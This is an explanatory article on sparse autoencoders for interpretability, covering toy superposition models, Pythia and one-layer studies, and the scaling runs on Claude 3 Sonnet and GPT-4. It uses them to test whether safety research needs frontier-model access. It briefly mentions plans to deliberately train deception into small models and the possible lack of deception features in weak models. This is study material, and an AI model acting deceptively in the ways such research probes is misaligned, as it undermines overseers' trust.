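# Scaling sparse autoencoders from toy models to production language models

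## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that safety research needs frontier models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into many parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, hope that each part stands for one concept a person can recognise, such as a city, a bug in a program or a sarcastic tone. They first tried the method on toy networks and very small language models. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, both commercial models. Public collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models followed.

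People have therefore run much the same technique on networks of very different sizes, both inside and outside the large companies. That makes SAEs a useful case for checking the frontier-access claim, the broader claim that some alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) is possible only with frontier-scale models, the largest and most capable of their time.

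### Activations, and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information through a running total called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

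Reading a network one neuron (a single unit inside a layer) at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The residual stream is no easier to read, because its individual coordinates have no special status. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before.

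### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, a natural replacement is a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons or coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent each concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

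*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) puts the hypothesis in one line. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ numbers,

$$\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{z}$$

where the columns of the matrix $A$ are the feature directions and $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of non-negative strengths, at most $K$ of them above zero. The formula is tidier than the state of the theory. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two assumptions inside it, that a layer represents features linearly and that a later layer can read them out linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family, whose members differ over which representations count as the same.

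The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which would explain why neurons are polysemantic even if features are clean directions. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even when a later layer must be able to read them linearly. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that this interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most text, because two sparse features are seldom active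 together and the network's non-linear steps can filter out the faint noise.

### From dictionary learning to the autoencoder

Finding the features is then a known mathematical problem called dictionary learning, which means finding a large set of directions such that each activation is a weighted sum of a few of them. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation, and only the sparsity requirement narrows them down. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a version of this for cases where the hypothesis holds exactly and the data contain a rich enough range of feature combinations. In those cases, any dictionary that efficiently balances its size against the number of features it uses per input is either the true dictionary or needs at least twice as many features for some input. Real activations may not meet these conditions.

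Finding the sparsest description exactly is computationally intractable in general. Good approximate methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues chose a cruder one, the sparse autoencoder, because it can handle very large datasets and is only about as powerful as a layer of the language model itself. A stronger method might find structure that the model cannot use.

An SAE has two layers. Its encoder takes an activation from the subject model, the language model under study, and computes $F$ numbers called latents:

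$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. $F$ is the dictionary size, usually much larger than $D$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per latent, scaled by that latent's value, plus a learned constant $\mathbf{c}$:

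$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss small on average over many activations, here in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Claude 3 Sonnet:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\right]$$

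The squared error term rewards accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty grows with latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty weights each latent by $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, the length of its direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by shrinking its latents and lengthening its directions to compensate. Training uses no labels. Many papers call the latents features, but a latent can be active without representing any concept, so it is useful to distinguish the two terms.

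In a toy example, activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with directions $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(-0.6,0.8)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(-0.6,-0.8)$, each of length 1. The encoder weights are the same vectors, every encoder offset is $-0.2$, the decoder constant is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The input activation is $\mathbf{x}=(1.8,\,0.1)$.

| Latent | $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ | After the offset | After ReLU |
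|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.16 | −1.36 | 0 |

One latent is active, and the reconstruction is $1.6 \times (1,0) = (1.6,\,0)$. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$, the penalty is $0.4 \times 1.6 = 0.64$, and the loss is 0.69.

Setting latent 1 to 1.875 and latent 2 to 0.125 reconstructs $(1.8,\,0.1)$ exactly, but the penalty is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.80$. Training therefore favors the sparser, slightly wrong answer, which has a loss of 0.69. Setting latent 1 to the seemingly correct 1.8 would give a loss of 0.73. The L1 penalty thus makes active latents systematically too small, a defect that later SAE designs try to repair. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the exact answer has a loss of 0.02, lower than the 0.028 or so for the best single-latent answer. A dictionary's sparsity therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

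### Measuring and using an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; in the toy case it is 1. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. Researchers consider the two metrics together because allowing more latents per token makes reconstruction easier. A dead latent is one that never activates over a long sample, usually 10 million tokens. Dead latents use computation during training without describing anything in the activations.

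Researchers can't learn what a latent means from these numbers, so they look at the passages that activate it most. Large dictionaries hold far more latents than people can review this way, so researchers use language models for much of the work. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from example passages, and researchers test the description on new text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats each description as a hypothesis that should also be tested on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the examples but lack the concept.

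Steering tests a latent by setting it to a chosen value while the model runs and observing how the output changes. In the toy case, raising latent 2 from 0 to 2 means adding $2\,\mathbf{d}_2$ to the activation, which moves it from $(1.8,\,0.1)$ to $(0.6,\,1.7)$. Replacing the activation with the decoder's output would instead give $(0.4,\,1.6)$, which leaves out the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Any change in behaviour might then come from that omission and not from the latent.

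Linear probes and transcoders are closely related to SAEs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, so its user must already know which concept to look for. A transcoder has sparse latents like an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it describes the layer's computation more than the information its activations represent.

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four ways these tools can succeed. The SAE may recover the true underlying structure, when that structure is known. A person may be able to describe its latents correctly. The latents may reflect computations that the model actually performs. Or they may help with a practical task. A latent can meet one of these criteria without meeting another. For example, steering with a latent can have a real and useful effect even though the model never uses that mechanism without intervention.

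### The frontier-access claim

The fullest statement of the claim is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company gives the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for its existence. It concedes that one could imagine a world in which smaller models were enough, and denies that this is ours, mainly because "large models are qualitatively different from smaller models". Four more specific reasons follow:

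- The most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model trains on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles, and debate between models.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models can supply convincing evidence of it.

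In a footnote, the company says that access through an API, which lets customers send text and receive replies, is not enough, and that it must develop AI systems itself for interpretability and some other work. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, likewise says that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology", and lists a shortage of computing power and a failed training run among the ways to lose that access.

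Only some of these arguments apply to SAEs. The method runs on small models, so it is not an example of a technique that needs large ones. How methods change with model size is directly relevant. When Templeton and colleagues set out to scale SAEs, they asked whether the method might fail on large models, either for practical engineering reasons or because large models work fundamentally differently. The concern about dangers near human-level capability also applies, since a weak model may have no feature for a kind of deception it cannot carry out.

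Anthropic did not claim that all safety research needs frontier models. The same document credits small language models with its early interpretability successes and announces plans to deliberately train traits such as deception into small models, because they are too weak to be dangerous. It also acknowledges that safety research on frontier models can speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. If small or open models would suffice for most of the work, much of that risk would be unnecessary, and this argument for building frontier models would be much weaker.

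### The case for small and open models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take nearly the opposite view. They want regulators to make each frontier developer release a small "analog" of its model, with 0.5 to 5 percent of the parameters, trained on the same data and distilled from the original (trained to imitate it). They argue that safety and interpretability methods developed on the analog transfer reliably to the full model.

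The evidence Upadhyay and colleagues cite is weaker than the word "reliably" suggests. In one experiment, researchers took a steering vector from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, translated it for models of 1.5 and 3 billion, and cut a planted bad behaviour from nearly 100 percent of trials to under 5 percent. In another, vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in one of 8 billion. None of the target models is near the frontier. Upadhyay and colleagues also credit *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, with a near one-to-one match between the features of a 70-million-parameter and a 1-billion-parameter model, but the dictionaries in that paper came from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. An analog of this kind still has to come from the company that owns the original, so under the proposal researchers would not need a large model but would still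 need the company's cooperation.

Another argument accepts that size may matter but points out that anyone can download large open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the proprietary frontier and lists easier safety research among their benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, as Anthropic's footnote does, that some interpretability work needs the model's parameters and not just an API, and includes such work in the research that open weights make possible. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good valuable to researchers, but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

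### Three meanings of access

Much of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "access", which can mean access to a larger subject model, to private weights, or to a large budget and the engineers to spend it.

Studying a larger model matters if some features or behaviours exist only above a certain size. Such a threshold would apply no matter who owned the model.

Access to private weights matters if a finding concerns one particular closed model, or a kind of training that no open model has had. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open model can stand in for a closed one and proposes ways to measure the match. With an API alone, an outsider can compare the two models' outputs and how those outputs change when parts of the input are removed, but can't compare their internals. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* proposes an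 alternative to releasing weights, an API that gives outside researchers the minimum access their work requires. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, points out that using a model to speed up research requires different permissions from studying the model itself, which depends far more on access to its internals.

Budget is the easiest of the three to overlook when a model's weights are open, but researchers still have to pay for computers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a model with 500 billion parameters take up a terabyte of memory, and the cost of training an SAE grows with the dictionary size and the amount of data. *NNsight and NDIF*, a project that lets researchers run experiments remotely on the internals of open models, reports a growing gap between the most capable models and those that researchers study in detail. A well-funded outsider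 could close part of that gap without any company's permission.

### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence from SAEs that safety research needs access to frontier models would be a finding that appears at large scale, does not appear at small scale with the same method, and cannot be obtained using open models.

The comparison has to use the same method because a company's large run usually differs from a university's small one in more than the model being studied. The large run may have a bigger dictionary, more training data and more people reading the results. If a small study with a small dictionary misses a concept, the cause may be the dictionary rather than the model. The concept may also have been present but nobody looked for it, so absence at small scale is the hardest condition to establish.

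The condition about open models separates the effect of a model's size from the effect of who owns it. If a feature appears in a large closed model and a large open one but never in a small one, researchers need large models to study it, but they do not need to work at the company that built the closed one. When open models are several months behind, though, a company may publish first simply because it had the model first. That head start can help safety work, but it does not show that the work required the closed model.

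Some findings require a frontier model only because they are about frontier models. For example, testing whether SAEs work on a frontier model requires access to one, but a positive result does little to support the broader claim that safety research needs frontier models if a large open model could have settled the same doubt about scale. SAE results are harder to apply to Anthropic's argument that some dangers arise only near human-level capability. If a model lacks those dangers, an SAE trained on it cannot show whether smaller models would have been enough to study them.

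## What experiments on small models had shown by late 2023

Most of what researchers had learned from small models before the 2024 runs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 came from four pieces of work published between September 2022 and October 2023. Anthropic led two of them, and people outside the large AI companies did the other two. This earlier work is the baseline for judging whether the 2024 runs revealed anything new.

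### Superposition in networks with known features

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard tested the superposition hypothesis by training tiny networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen.

Each input is a list $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero, meaning absent, with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then tries to restore it:

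$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the researchers assign.

When a network has two dimensions to represent five features, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If all five matter equally and each is present in only 5 percent of inputs, it stores them all, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. A version of the network without the final ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

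The pentagon shows how superposition works and how it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if each has length 1, their dot product is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. Directions two corners apart have a dot product of $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. The table gives the network's reading of each feature before and after it adds an offset of −0.31 and applies the ReLU. In the first case only feature 1 is present, at full strength, and in the second features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength.

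| Feature | Angle | Only 1 present: before | After | 1 and 3 present: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU sets the negative overlaps to zero and the offset cancels the positive ones. The offset also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, but the network can restore it to 1 by lengthening its directions to about 1.2 and using an offset of −0.45. When features 1 and 3 are both present, their readings fall to zero and feature 2, which is absent, gets a positive reading.

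Sparsity makes this tradeoff worthwhile. If each of the five features is present in 5 percent of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 2 inputs out of 100. A network that stored only two features would miss at least one of the other three in about 14 inputs out of 100.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that networks can compute on features stored in superposition. Calculating an absolute value normally takes two neurons per feature, but a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate it for more than 40 features. They expected superposition to carry over to real language models but were much less sure that the neat geometry would.

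Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" described two basic ways to deal with superposition, which were to build models without it or to find the feature directions after training. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later tried the first and abandoned it for dictionary learning, which takes the second approach. They had trained models in which neurons mostly activated one at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things, because doing so can lower the loss. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must distinguish four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours responding to two.

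### Recovering known features from synthetic data

An autoencoder can rebuild its input well without finding the directions that generated it. In December 2022, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested whether SAEs find those directions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did the work at Conjecture, a small AI safety company.

One experiment tested a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on synthetic data whose true features were known. The features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of about five of them. To make the data more lifelike, some features were made more common than others and some tended to occur together. The SAE was trained only on the sums. Its score was the average similarity between each true direction and the most similar direction in its learned dictionary, with 1 meaning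 perfect recovery.

The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers. This held across nearly a tenfold range of the L1 penalty, and with dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the true number of features. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE still reconstructed the data accurately but found the wrong directions. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the features, and in a real language model nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

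Sharkey's team proposed three indirect signs of success that can be checked without knowing the true features, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes agree with each other, and tried them on a six-layer language model they had trained themselves. The results looked too different from those on synthetic data to interpret. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned different directions, and even the largest had no dead latents, which suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because readers took it more seriously than he had intended, and he strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training.

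The report still had a large effect. Bricken and colleagues credit it with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was exploring them as one option among several. Researchers without a frontier model thus contributed a good deal to the idea of using SAEs to undo superposition in language models.

### A one-layer transformer at Anthropic

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published the most detailed study of the period. They studied a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection chosen partly so that others could repeat the work. The SAE took the activations of the layer's 512 neurons as input.

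"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a one-layer transformer because experiments on it took little compute and because, with no later layers, researchers could calculate almost directly how each latent changes the model's predictions. The paper acknowledged that features are more likely to be clean directions in such a simple model, so the results might not hold in deeper ones.

"Towards Monosemanticity" trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and analysed one with 4,096 latents most closely. It set aside 168 of those latents that never activated in 100 million examples and 292 that almost never did.

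The best-known example in *Towards Monosemanticity* is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. It doesn't activate on some Arabic text, such as the prefix meaning "the", where a second Arabic latent activates instead. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer, identical except for its random starting weights, contained a closely matching latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

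Another latent activates on DNA sequences written as strings of A, C, G and T. The researchers checked it against a simple rule that looks for those letters, and where the two disagreed the latent was nearly always right, for example when spaces interrupted the sequence. Other latents respond to Hebrew and to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A smaller dictionary had one base64 latent, which split into three in the 4,096-latent dictionary. One of the three responds to base64 that encodes readable text, a distinction nobody on the team had thought to look for.

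The team had picked these cases because they were easy to check. To judge typical latents, one team member rated the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored them out of 14, using examples from the full range of activation because many neurons look interpretable only at their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The comparison relies on one rater from the team and 412 scored samples.

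Automated tests also found latents easier to interpret than neurons. A language model used Claude's description of each latent or neuron to guess which tokens that latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This is stronger evidence than a match with the input text, because the SAE never sees the model's output during training.

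To test whether the latents reflected what the model had learned or only patterns in the text, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Apart from latents for single tokens, they found almost none they could interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) complicates this result by reporting broadly similar SAE quality metrics for random and trained transformers.

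The SAE also left part of the model's behaviour unexplained. Replacing the neurons' activity with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions 21 percent as much as switching the neurons off, so the SAE recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution. The largest SAE recovered 94.5 percent. The team warned against reading too much into these figures because they expected a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would need more latents than the last.

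Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who did not work on the paper, replicated its core result almost immediately. He trained an SAE on an open one-layer model, found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable, and released two SAEs with a tutorial. However, more than half of his latents were very rarely active and had almost the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

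### Pythia models outside the large companies

A month before Anthropic's paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) had reported similar results on multi-layer models. The five researchers came from the open-model non-profit EleutherAI, the training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, where Sharkey then worked. They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

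A typical training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took under an hour on one GPU. Anthropic's main run used at least 160 times as much data. The group relied on larger models only to describe and score latents. They used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for this, with credits from OpenAI, and needed only API access.

GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from five passages that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on ten other passages, and the correlation between predicted and real activity was the score. These are the first five latents from one layer, in their arbitrary order in the dictionary:

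| GPT-4's description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

A high score shows that a description predicts a latent's activity, but the latent may not stand for one concept, since the highest-scoring description lists several unrelated things. The comparison between methods is more informative. On average, latents scored well above individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of the small model, the latents scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored barely better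 than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs might work less well there, or that late latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

Their causal test used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in Bob's place and saved the values of the latents at one layer. They then ran the original sentence and moved a chosen set $F$ of latents to the saved values, which changes the activation at each token to

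$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

where $c_j$ is the latent's original value, $\bar{c}_j$ its value in the "Vanessa" run and $\mathbf{f}_j$ its direction. If these latents carry the relevant information, the model's predictions should move towards those of the "Vanessa" run.

Editing the sparse autoencoders' features brought the model as close to the target output as editing PCA directions did, with fewer and smaller changes. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. The sparser dictionaries could not match the target output completely because they had lost more of the original activation. The test covered one simple task with 50 examples, and the group said that more work was needed to confirm that the result applied to other behaviour.

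"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" examined some latents individually. One activates almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the probability that the next token is "s". Others activate on apostrophes in "don't" or "I'll".

The SAEs lost information here too. When the group replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so the model had become much worse at predicting text. The method also worked poorly on the neurons inside the layers, where many latents were dead. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to study.

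### What the small models left open

By October 2023, two groups had found interpretable latents that affected the models' output in the expected way, in both one-layer and multi-layer networks. The concepts these latents represented were simple. Many of Anthropic's latents represented a common word in a particular context, and one dictionary had over a hundred for "the". Other latents responded to text about Australia or Canada, but the team saw nothing clearly like the emotion neurons that earlier researchers had reported in a model trained on images and text. Neither paper described a latent for deception or similar behaviour that worries safety researchers, though models this weak may not have any.

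Researchers also had no reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Bricken and colleagues relied on reconstruction error, the number of active latents and their own reading of examples, and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy fell smoothly as they increased sparsity, with no point that stood out as the right setting. They took this as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to break up the activations.

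The largest doubt was whether the method would scale. The Conjecture team had already warned that extracting features from the biggest models might take more compute than training them. They based this partly on the feature count that Sharkey later regretted. Cunningham and colleagues called the method scalable and noted that it took orders of magnitude less compute than training the original models. That was true of their runs, but their main dictionaries had only about twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions.

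Bricken and colleagues estimated how large an SAE for a larger model might be. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times that size would have a million latents. Each latent needs 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the SAE for that one layer would have about 20 billion parameters. Because many features are rare, training it might also require a substantial fraction of the text used to train the model. They too thought that training the SAE could take more compute than training the original model. They did not know whether the best ratio of latents to neurons would stay the same as models grew, or how much more data larger models would require. They wanted scaling laws, formulas that predict such quantities from smaller runs.

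They were still optimistic, citing the Pythia results and their own preliminary results. They thought much of the field's progress now depended on a hard engineering problem, "which frontier AI labs have significant expertise in". This is an argument for access to budget and engineers.

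## How cost and quality grow with dictionary size

In the first half of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each published scaling laws for SAEs and successfully trained a very large dictionary on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 respectively. The scaling laws described how fast the compute needed for training grows with dictionary size, and Anthropic's results suggested that even its largest dictionary was far from complete.

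### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons, so the SAE needs less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, one can therefore train a large dictionary on little data or a smaller one on more. To find the best balance, Anthropic researchers trained many SAEs with different combinations and recorded the lowest loss at each compute budget. *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes their earlier use of this procedure on a four-layer transformer, and it also worked on Claude. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power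 law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute the runs used. The team had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so it used the training loss as a proxy. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but the team had little confidence that the loss was the best measure.

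In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The share of dead latents differed greatly. The table also includes OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Subject model | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
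|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as its middle one but only about four times as many live ones. An OpenAI dictionary half the size of Anthropic's largest had more live latents.

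### Keeping latents alive

With the ReLU encoder, a latent learns only from tokens on which it is active. If its weights drift to a point where it never activates, it gets no training signal that could reactivate it, so it stays dead.

In April 2024 Anthropic thought it had largely solved the problem of dead latents. Its new training recipe left fewer than 1 percent of latents dead, and it had trained dictionaries with up to "single digit millions" of latents on transformers of various sizes without trouble. A month later it reported that 35 percent of the latents in its 4-million-latent dictionary for Claude were dead. The larger model or the larger dictionary may have been responsible, but Anthropic did not separate their effects.

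Gao and colleagues found that two changes prevented most dead latents. One is tied initialization, in which each latent's encoder weights start out pointing the same way as its decoder direction, so a new latent responds to the same pattern it adds to the reconstruction. Tom Conerly and others at Anthropic published the same idea at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier kept the two sets of weights equal throughout training.

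The other change is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that gives dead latents something to learn from. At each step, training takes the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct,

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

and has a few hundred of the dead latents, those closest to activating, try to reconstruct it. Their squared error enters the main loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. This raises the cost of training by about 10 percent. OpenAI's version resembles "ghost grads", a method that Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic had described in January 2024.

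Anthropic's April recipe already had tied initialization but no auxiliary loss like OpenAI's. This suggests the auxiliary loss is one reason OpenAI had a lower share of dead latents, although the two companies' runs differed in many other ways.

OpenAI compared fixes for dead latents on GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 with a 768-dimensional residual stream, so neither the problem nor its solution required GPT-4. Without the fixes, up to 90 percent of the latents in a 2-million-latent dictionary died. Because a large dictionary on a small model was enough to reproduce the failure, a well-funded university group could have studied it too.

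### Choosing which latents stay active

OpenAI also removed the L1 penalty, which makes active latents too small. The statistician Robert Tibshirani described this shrinking effect in 1996, and Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey pointed it out in SAEs in 2024. Templeton and colleagues kept the penalty, though they believed the penalty significantly harmed their SAEs regardless of dictionary size.

OpenAI's replacement was TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had introduced in 2013. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero:

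$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the encoder weights and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned constant that the decoder adds back. The main loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produces it. In the toy example with the activation $(1.8,\,0.1)$, the SAE with the L1 penalty kept latent 1 at 1.6 and had a squared error of 0.05. With TopK, $k = 1$ and no offset, latent 1 stays at 1.8 and the error falls to 0.01.

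Gao and colleagues tested whether L1 and TopK SAEs assign the right values to their active latents. They fixed the set of active latents on each token and searched for the values that best reconstructed the activation. For SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these values were on average larger than the encoder's. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must also have selected better latents or learned better directions.

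Several groups were working on the same defect:

- Wright and Sharkey kept the standard SAE and afterwards trained one correction factor per latent.
- Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is.
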